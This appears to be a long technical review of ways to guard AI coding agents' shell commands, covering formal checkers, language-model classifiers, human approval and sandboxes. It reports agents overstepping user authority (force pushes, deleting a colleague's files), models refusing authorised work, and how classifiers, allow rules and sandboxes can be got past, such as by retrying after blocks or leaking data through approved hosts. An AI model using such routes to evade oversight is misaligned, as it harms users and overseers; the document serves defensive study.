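Under Li's read-only policy, ShellPlan refers `make test` to a person because `make` isn't on the list of permitted programs. If a user writes a policy that permits `make`, the first theorem guarantees that ShellPlan starts `make` with the argument `test`. The second theorem doesn't apply, and ShellPlan marks the command as outside its specifications.

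A specification for `make` wouldn't solve the problem, because it could restrict only the arguments, and the effects come from the Makefile. The same problem arises with `pytest`, which runs a project's Python tests, and `npm`, which runs scripts the project supplies.

Li measured the difference by replaying commands from 48 recorded agent runs on real software projects, with a policy that also permitted pytest and the comparison tool `diff`. ShellPlan allowed 398 commands. Of these, 348 used only specified utilities, and none of them broke the read-only rules except by refreshing git's index. The other 50 used at least one unspecified utility, so the theorem didn't cover them. Of those, 44 broke the rules, all of them pytest runs. Test runs often write cache files and start other programs, so these violations may not have harmed anyone.

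### What ShellPlan stops, and what it costs

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases. Li also tested ten language models, giving each nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks under four conditions. All three guards had the same permissions, which allowed 15 inspection commands. Nobody was present to approve anything else, so a question to the user counted as a refusal.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
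|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Li calculates that 0 out of 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.1%. Even that figure assumes the runs are independent, but they repeat nine tasks.

Much of the loss on harmless tasks came from the four smaller models. With ShellPlan, they completed 18 of 40 tasks, compared with 33 without a guard, while the six strongest models completed 56 of 60. Li had also made the test harder for ShellPlan by including four harmless tasks, out of ten, that explicitly asked for shell features it doesn't support. After a refusal, the models often finished another way, usually by rewriting the command. A capable agent can therefore work within a small part of Bash, at least on tasks like these. But the tasks can't have required running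 the project's own code, since the strongest models completed nearly all of them with inspection commands and a tool for reading files.

The share of read-only commands that ShellPlan stops depends on who writes them. In one collection of 161 read-only commands it stopped 12, or 7.5%, and it allowed none of 316 commands that weren't read-only. In recordings of real agents it stopped 221 of 564 read-only commands, or 39%. One of those agents, OpenHands, begins every command with `cd`, so ShellPlan allowed none of its 108 read-only commands. Across all the recordings, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for 198 of the 221 stops. Li thinks ShellPlan could support both, which would remove most of these stops without weakening the guarantee.

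Replacing the shell can also produce wrong output, because ShellPlan has to reproduce Bash's behaviour. An agent that receives wrong output may draw the wrong conclusion even if no file changes. On 343 commands from the recorded runs, ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly. In a separate collection, one command that ShellPlan allowed printed `test=` in ShellPlan but `test=hello world` in Bash.

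No command checker covers what the agent's own software does without a command from the model. While testing ShellPlan inside Codex, Li found that Codex could start a program chosen by an untrusted project before the model had proposed any command.

### Replacing the programs as well as the shell

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, avoids Li's assumption about utilities by writing its own utilities. Its restricted shell, rshell, lets AI systems inspect a customer's servers. According to Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, every command in rshell is a purpose-built version written in the programming language Go. When an agent runs `cat`, rshell uses Datadog's version instead of the one installed on the server. Datadog's versions leave out the options that write files or start outside programs.

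In its normal mode, rshell contains no command that can write a file, so no combination of its commands can write one. It can therefore run loops and conditions, which ShellPlan rejects, without predicting what they will do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this guarantee, because the answer to "does it change a file?" is "no" for every rshell script in this mode.

Datadog's *rshell* (2026), the project's technical description, sets out a policy that blocks everything by default. Whoever installs rshell must list the permitted commands and folders. The folder list also protects private files from being read, which Li's theorems don't cover. However, three commands can read fixed system information regardless of which folders are listed. An optional mode allows writing in chosen folders. The person installing rshell can also connect outside programs, but this brings back the assumptions that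 rshell otherwise avoids.

Datadog states these limits without proving them. They hold only if none of rshell's several dozen commands contains a mistake that breaks them. The project includes an analysis tool that restricts which library functions the source files may use, which could support part of an argument that the limits hold. But rshell runs inside a larger Datadog program, so a serious flaw in one command could expose whatever that program is allowed to access. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* acknowledges this limitation in a similar product, which it calls "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox".

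rshell doesn't help with `make test` because it has no `make`, and a version of `make` that couldn't start compilers or write files would be useless to a developer.

### Contracts that cover the programs a script starts

*SHILL*, an older research scripting language (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014), does cover `make`. A SHILL script can use a file only if its caller gives it a capability, an unforgeable token that permits particular operations on that file. Each script comes with a contract that lists the capabilities it needs and what it may do with them. A user reads the contract, which is usually much shorter than the script, and decides which capabilities to grant.

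When a SHILL script starts an ordinary program, the operating system confines that program, and everything it starts, to the same capabilities. Moore and colleagues demonstrated this with a script that grades programming homework by compiling and running students' code. A student might try to copy another's solution or alter the tests. The contract limits both the script and the student's code to reading one submission and the tests and writing to a grade file and a working folder, with no network access.

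If an agent ran `make test` under a SHILL contract that allowed only reading in the folder `data`, any attempt by the Makefile to delete the folder would fail, even if nobody had read the Makefile first. The guarantee assumes that the operating system's kernel and SHILL have no exploitable flaws, and that the contract is strict enough. A contract that let the tests delete anything in the project would also let them delete `data`.

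Writing the contract takes work, because programs need more access than people expect. Even `cat` needs eight capabilities beyond its own program file, its input and its output. While developing the grading script, Moore and colleagues found several times that they had granted too little access for it to run. The finished version took 1.13 times as long to run as the original Bash script. A search that created more than 15,000 separate sandboxes took six times as long as usual.

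Later work does some of these checks before the script runs. *Bounded Refinement Types* (2015) checks a script's privileges when it is compiled, and *LACUNA* (2026) runs an agent's code only after a compiler has checked the capabilities it uses.

### Does the proof cover only the easy commands?

Developers want agents to build programs and run tests, and ShellPlan's second theorem covers neither. The read-only policy let 348 of the 1,457 shell commands in the recorded agent runs, about 24%, run without prompting the user. Better specifications wouldn't raise that share much, because only 221 of the commands that ShellPlan stopped were read-only. To let most of the rest run, a user would have to choose a looser policy or permit programs that the theorem doesn't cover.

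The objection is right about the scope of the proof, but the commands the proof covers are harder to check than they look. All eight production checkers that Li tested allowed harmful uses of everyday inspection tools. Safely clearing a quarter of an agent's commands also removes many of the prompts that lead people to write blanket allow rules. Because ShellPlan marks the commands outside its specifications, a harness could send only those to a stronger form of protection.

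One approach is to run the command first and judge it afterwards. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command on a disposable copy of the files, records what it does, and holds back its network requests. The system keeps the changes only if the policy permits everything it observed. If `make test` deletes `data`, it deletes only the copy's version, and the system can discard that change.

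Machine-checked proofs show that Tether's policy has the intended properties, such as keeping secret data on the computer. But the proofs concern abstract actions such as "read" and "copy", and they assume that Tether correctly translates a program's recorded behaviour into those actions. Sistla and colleagues test the translation but don't prove it correct. They also assume that the kernel works correctly, as does the software that records the behaviour, copies the files and intercepts the network requests. Tether doesn't yet analyse what happens inside databases or background processes, although it can block access to them. It also can't recognise a malicious change to code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

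## Who decides the uncertain cases: people and language models

When a conservative checker can't clear a command, it passes the command to a reviewer, so the system is only as reliable as that reviewer. The reviewer may be a person, as in Claude Code's Manual mode, or a language model, as in its auto mode. Anthropic calls this model a classifier.

Suppose that the checker itself allows a share a of harmful commands and passes a share q to the reviewer, who approves a share r of those. The share of harmful commands that run is:

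**a + q × r**

For a sound checker, a is zero. If the checker also never refuses a command outright, every harmful command goes to the reviewer, so q is 1 and the miss rate of the whole system is r. Proving the checker sound does not lower r.

### How carefully people read prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it gave the figure as 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

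A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts. To measure how well people review, an experimenter has to show them commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's counts:

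| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

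Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than developers who were. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. The experiment is good evidence about people who click through prompts in the middle of other work, but it doesn't show what a careful expert can achieve.

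Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People may also defer to the agent whose work they are reviewing. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Each choice had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a permission prompt also gives the agent a chance to influence the reviewer, because it shows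 the agent's own description of the command.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode removes that description before the classifier reviews a command. According to Anthropic's documentation of the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except read-only lookups. Anthropic withholds the results of those actions. It also withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier that the user had "implicitly approved" something.

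Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, a classifier that doesn't see results can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some information. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there are any.

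The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it answers, and the second answer is final. Anthropic's March 2026 tests show the effect of the second stage:

| | Harmless actions stopped, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real overeager ones | Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
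|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of harmless actions stopped from about 850 to 40, but it let through 39 more of the synthetic leaks. The first stage alone would be more conservative, but it would stop about one harmless action in twelve, so Anthropic accepted more misses.

After a block, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule the action broke, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. A person is therefore the last reviewer when one is present. In runs with no one to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

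In auto mode, Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier returns no readable verdict, but this rule does not stop an unsafe action that the classifier wrongly approves.

### What the miss rates measure

The 17% figure means about nine misses among 52 actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, and the classifier might do worse on those.

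Anthropic's August figures come from other tests, so they don't show whether the 17% has improved. In the experiment with testers, the classifier missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

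In a third test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

In the same test, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded when it had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when it used Auto-review. Like the language-model guard in Li's benchmark, Auto-review stopped most attacks but not all. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review.

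### Several dangerous attempts in one session

Even a modest miss rate can add up. If the classifier misses each dangerous attempt with probability m, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of k attempts is:

**1 − (1 − m)ᵏ**

With m = 0.17 and k = 4, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. It is 31% at the low end of the confidence interval for m (9%) and 76% at the high end (30%). The limit of three blocks in a row helps only a little, because the chance is already 43% after three attempts.

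The classifier's errors are probably not independent, though, because it judges every attempt against much the same conversation. If it wrongly takes a remark by the user as permission for the first attempt, it will probably do so again for the second. In the extreme case, it either misses all four attempts or blocks them all. The chance of at least one miss is then only 17%, but any miss means that all four actions run.

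Refusals can also help an agent get through. An agent that learns which rule it broke will try something different, and the change may make the new attempt succeed. If each of four attempts has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is between 17%, if they all succeed or fail together, and 68% (4 × 17%), if no two ever succeed in the same session. An attacker who looks for the classifier's weak points could also raise the 17% itself.

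The classifier's verdicts also vary by chance. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained three sets of verdicts from Claude Code's classifier on the same 24 actions, all of which it should have blocked. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so an action it blocks once may pass on another try.

### When harm depends on what the user wanted

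In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

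Better program analysis wouldn't have prevented these misses. The condition for a harmless command was that its effects lie within the policy. When consent matters, the policy depends on what the user has authorised, written here as u:

**Eff(s, σ) ⊆ P(u)**

Suppose two users have identical projects in which `make test` deletes the folder `data`. One considers the folder disposable, and the other needs it. The command, the state of the computer and the effects are the same for both, but the command harms only the second user. Even an analyser that predicted Eff perfectly could not distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one.

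Users rarely state everything that u contains. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that had a clear goal but were deliberately vague about details such as which items to change. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks.

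Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code, to Codex and to a third agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved it.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier actions. The reviewing models had no way to know these rules, although they could have blocked the actions for lack of clear permission. Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request saying which items the agent could change, and submitted the same actions again:

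| Product | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Unauthorised actions missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error. It also changed what the agents did, and none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 new runs with the scope stated. These results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, while real users will forget to mention some things.

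Stronger models didn't make up for the missing information. With the original requests, OpenAI's stronger model missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, and its default model missed 77. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's default reviewer, it refused all the second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but false positives on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

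Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings under a common procedure. Once the scope was clear, giving the reviewers the results of earlier actions cut the overall miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show who owns the job, but an earlier listing may. Anthropic's decision to withhold results therefore reduces accuracy somewhat. It may still be right, because Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when those results contain hostile text.

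A reviewer can also recognise that an action is unauthorised and approve it anyway. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 described the potential damage as small, contained or reversible.

Models can also err towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) reports that leading models refused authorised work 471 times and allowed unsafe work only 15 times. The worst failures came in cases where the evidence had already ruled out a previously real risk. These models were too cautious about familiar dangers even when the facts were available, whereas the reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested often lacked the facts.

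According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code users must now be specific when they give permission to lift a block. Telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the message has to name the branch. Users can also set limits, such as "don't push", and the classifier should enforce them. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

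### Settling the clear cases by rule

*CARE*, whose checker examines each command on its own, tries to limit how often a language model has to decide. Fixed rules first rewrite the command in a standard form. They then give it four scores between 0 and 1, based on the kind of program it runs, the files it touches, any known dangerous patterns it matches, and its structure:

**score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure**

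CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it refuses if any single piece of evidence is strong enough. Otherwise it asks a language model, which has instructions to refuse when unsure. The model receives the command and the evidence but not the conversation, so it can't take consent into account.

In a test with 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands, CARE stopped 75.91% of the dangerous ones and 0.91% of the harmless ones. It consulted the model on only 23 of the 549 commands, which kept the average checking time to 2.32 milliseconds. Consulting the model let through three harmless file transfers that the rules would have stopped.

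The 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed never reached the model, because the rules had already allowed them. In the formula a + q × r, these misses count toward a, so a better reviewer wouldn't have prevented any of them. CARE isn't conservative, because it allows any command for which its rules find too little evidence of danger. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would have let the rules stop 96.82% of the dangerous commands, but also 23.10% of the harmless ones.

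The usefulness of such a checker depends on how common dangerous commands are. If 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE stops about 76 of those 100 and misses 24. It also stops about 90 harmless commands, so most of its alarms are false.

The language model made CARE less safe in another test, which used 600 commands that the same model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without any guard, 74.83% of these commands ran successfully in an isolated container. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.33%, but letting the model overrule the rules in doubtful cases raised it to 52.50%, or 91 more commands. The paper suggests that the model may have been too lenient because it was reviewing its own attacks.

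### Which decisions people keep

Although people missed most of the dangerous commands in an experiment, Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Reviewing a few important actions is a different task from answering dozens of permission prompts while trying to do something else. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans.

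*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how some of Anthropic's customers limit what auto mode can approve. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. These rules block any matching command without relying on the judgement of a person or a model.

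## Sandboxes: limiting effects instead of predicting them

A sandbox can protect a file even if nobody knows what a command will do. It lets the command start, and the operating system refuses any step that its policy forbids. Because a sandbox doesn't have to predict what the command will do, it avoids the limits that undecidability places on such predictions.

No checker can always judge the command "run P, then delete f" correctly, because it would have to determine whether P halts. A sandbox that protects f can simply let P run. The file survives whether or not P halts, because the shell tries to delete f only after P finishes, and the operating system then blocks the deletion. A sandbox also isn't defeated by a command that runs a checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, because a sandbox gives no verdict in advance.

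In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider use "execution monitor" for a mechanism that watches a program's steps and intervenes before a forbidden one. They point out that a monitor may intervene after the program has done part of its work, whereas a check before the run leaves nothing to undo. If a sandbox stops an installation script at its tenth step, the files from the first nine steps remain. Tether avoids this problem by running each command on a disposable copy of the files.

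### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main danger as a legitimate user who wrote a program to take control of the operating system. Coding agents create a similar problem because their commands already run under the user's account.

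Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A command checker fails the second requirement. It reads `make test` once, before the command starts, and doesn't see the files that `make` and its child programs open later.

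Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. One could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Several teams of testers had broken into it. Anderson added that even a team's failure to find anything would not show that the system was secure.

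### What a monitor can and can't enforce

A monitor knows only what a program has done so far and what it is about to do. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what follows from this. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy meets three conditions:

- Each run passes or fails on its own, whatever the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
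- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

If x is a run and x[1..i] is its first i steps, the last two conditions together amount to:

**x breaks the policy if and only if x[1..i] breaks it for some i**

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, because it forbids some bad event from ever happening. "No file outside the project changes" is one, and the bad event is the first change to an outside file.

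Policies about secrets usually fail the first condition. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output for a different secret, which a monitor can't determine from a single run. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor then only has to record whether the program has read a file. But this policy also blocks harmless messages, so a monitor can produce false positives too.

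Monitors also can't make a program do something useful. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it. A sandbox can likewise stop a test run after ten minutes but can't make the tests finish by then.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because time keeps passing even if it stops the program. Hamlen and colleagues add a case in which the monitor acts too late. A service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. To verify the declaration, the monitor would have to predict that the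 first program will never use the resource again. If it waits until the first program does, two programs already hold the resource. Waiting therefore works only if the monitor can still block the harmful step when it comes.

Hamlen and colleagues also compared monitoring with two alternatives. Static checking accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Rewriting changes a program before it runs, so that the new version always obeys the policy and behaves as before if the original already obeyed it. "Yes" in this table means that a method can stop every violation without hindering any program that complies:

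| Policy | Static checking | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file didn't exist | no | no | yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | no | no | no |

A monitor can normally enforce any satisfiable policy that a static checker can enforce exactly, by doing the same analysis when the program loads. For the secret file, a rewriter changes the program so that directory listings omit the file. The rewriter doesn't have to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file. Many sandboxes get a similar effect by hiding folders from the programs inside them.

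### How an agent's sandbox works

A program normally can't reach the disk or the network directly. It has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. Because every file access goes through the kernel, the kernel can act as a reference monitor.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describe how Claude Code uses this. On Linux, it runs a sandboxed command as follows:

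1. Claude Code determines which folders and internet hosts the command may use. By default, the command can write only in the working directory, read most of the computer, and contact only approved hosts.
2. Claude Code starts a tool called Bubblewrap, which gives the command a restricted view of the filesystem.
3. The command's only route to the internet is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy forwards requests to approved hosts and asks the user about new ones.
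4. Bubblewrap starts the shell. The shell and every program that it starts inherit the same limits.
5. If a program tries to write elsewhere, the kernel returns an error. The harness passes the program's output, including any error message, to the model.

Anthropic stresses that a sandbox needs to limit access to both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent could send out any private key it can read, and without file limits, it could change something outside the sandbox and regain access to the network. With both in place, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking the user, and Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

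These are the main mechanisms that agents can use:

| Mechanism | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Linux | Gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network |
| Landlock | Linux | Lets a program restrict its own access to files, network ports and some special powers |
| seccomp | Linux | Filters the system calls that a program can make |
| Seatbelt | macOS | Limits a program's file and network access according to a written profile |
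| Virtual machine | most systems | Runs a separate operating system on simulated hardware |

Claude Code uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Cursor also uses Seatbelt, and on Linux it uses Landlock, with Bubblewrap as a fallback. Codex combines Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux.

A program can use Landlock without an administrator's help. Once a program has restricted itself, it can add restrictions but can't remove any, and every program it starts afterwards inherits them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). When several sets of rules apply, the kernel allows access only if all of them permit it.

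Seccomp filters also pass from parent to child, but they work at a lower level. A filter can block the system call that opens a network connection, for instance, but it can't check which file a program is opening, because the call to open a file contains only the memory address of the file's name. Sandboxes therefore combine seccomp with a mechanism that can restrict access to particular files.

Kernel checks avoid several problems that a command checker faces. The kernel checks only the resulting system calls, so the outcome doesn't depend on how Bash parses the line, what its variables contain, or which options a program supports. The kernel also checks a file when a program opens it, after following any symbolic links, so another program can't bypass the check by swapping the file between the check and the open.

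Bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt all rely on the same kernel as the user's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes control of that kernel must still get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host computer. Anderson discussed a design of this kind in 1972, in which a small security kernel lets each user run an operating system of their choice. Cursor's cloud agents each have a dedicated machine and never ask for approval. This separation protects the user's computer but not the copy of the project inside the machine.

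### Running `make test` in a sandbox

Suppose that an agent runs `make test` in a sandbox that blocks unapproved servers. The result depends on what the Makefile's commands attempt and on whether the project is writable:

| What the Makefile's commands attempt | Read-only sandbox | Sandbox with a writable project |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests that write no files | works | works |
| Save test results in the project | fails | works |
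| Delete the project's folder `data` | fails | works |
| Delete a folder in the user's home directory | fails | fails |
| Send a file to an unapproved server | fails | fails |

These results would be the same if nobody had read the Makefile, if an attacker had rewritten it a moment earlier, or if make had started ten other programs before the one that did the damage.

But a sandbox that makes the whole project writable doesn't protect `data`, because it allows deletions the user would regret as well as those the user wants. A read-only sandbox protects the folder but breaks any test run that has to write a file. Claude Code's settings let the user make `data` read-only and leave the rest of the project writable, but someone has to think of doing this before the command runs.

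### When approval switched the sandbox off

Li tested Codex's read-only sandbox on Linux with three suites of harmful commands. None left a lasting change in the places Li monitored. Li then looked at the same mode with a user's allow rules for common inspection tools. If every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran the command without the sandbox.

| Suite | Harmful commands | Lasting changes in the sandbox, without allow rules | Commands that an allow rule would free from the sandbox |
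|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 33 | 0 | 7 |
| Harmful uses of inspection tools | 55 | 0 | 39 |
| Changes to the project's files | 28 | 0 | 15 |

Li derived the last column from the checker's verdicts and confirmed the behaviour in ten live runs, five with each of two language models. All ten had the forbidden effect, and Codex didn't start the sandbox in any of them.

As with Li's other tests, the zeros don't give a failure rate. They also cover only lasting changes to files, so they don't show whether a command could read a secret. The better reason to trust the sandbox is that the kernel applies the same rule to every program.

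Li also tested the mode in which Codex may write inside the project. None of 968 attack commands changed a monitored file outside the project. In the tests of changes to the project's own files, the sandbox blocked all eight that targeted git's data and allowed all 20 that targeted ordinary files, as intended.

OpenAI's documentation says that allow rules let commands run outside the sandbox, so the behaviour isn't entirely unexpected. But a user who selects read-only mode and then allows a tool for sorting text probably expects both settings to apply. The allow rule was meant to save the user a prompt, but it also removed the sandbox that would have contained the checker's mistake.

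Let B be the set of effects that a sandbox permits, and Eff_B(s, σ) the effects of running command s inside it. The sandbox's guarantee is:

**For every s and every σ: Eff_B(s, σ) ⊆ B**

The checker's answer C(s) doesn't appear in this formula, so no mistake by the checker can break the guarantee. But if approval switches the sandbox off, the guarantee covers only the commands the checker didn't approve, and every false negative runs outside the sandbox.

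Li therefore proposes that approval should never relax the sandbox. Schneider's work supports this design, since monitors that run together enforce all of their policies at once. A harmful command then has to get past the checker and also do its damage within B.

Current products don't follow this rule strictly. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may propose running it again outside, which normally requires the user's permission. Cursor can send the repeat attempt to its classifier, and Codex's Auto-review judges similar requests. These exceptions are practical because some programs, such as the container program Docker, don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and people who can't get their work done may switch the sandbox off altogether.

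Often, though, the user can extend the sandbox instead of leaving it. If a build needs to write to one more folder, the user can add that folder to B in Claude Code's settings and leave the other limits in place. An organisation can also prevent commands from running outside the sandbox, except those it has listed.

Commands may also run without a sandbox even though nobody approved that. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, perhaps because Bubblewrap isn't installed, it shows a warning and by default runs commands unsandboxed. A setting makes Claude Code stop instead, which is the conservative choice. Landlock has a similar weakness. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and skip the rest, so the same program can have weaker limits on an older kernel. For instance, the first versions of Landlock couldn't restrict network connections.

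### Ways out that the sandbox doesn't monitor

In the formula, effects stay within B. For this to protect the user, B must match what the user wants, the kernel must enforce B correctly, and every route out of the sandbox must be checked. Programs outside the sandbox also mustn't trust files that a sandboxed program has written.

Some routes around a sandbox are easy to overlook. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not its built-in tools for editing files or controlling the screen, which have separate permission checks. A command's output also leaves the sandbox, because the harness sends it to the model. If a test prints a password, the password becomes part of the conversation, and the agent could repeat it through a tool the sandbox doesn't cover.

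Secrets can also leak through approved hosts. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com could let data leak, and Cursor's default list includes GitHub, GitLab and dozens of sites that distribute software. Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a program might therefore reach unapproved hosts, and it advises users who need stronger limits to install a proxy that inspects the traffic.

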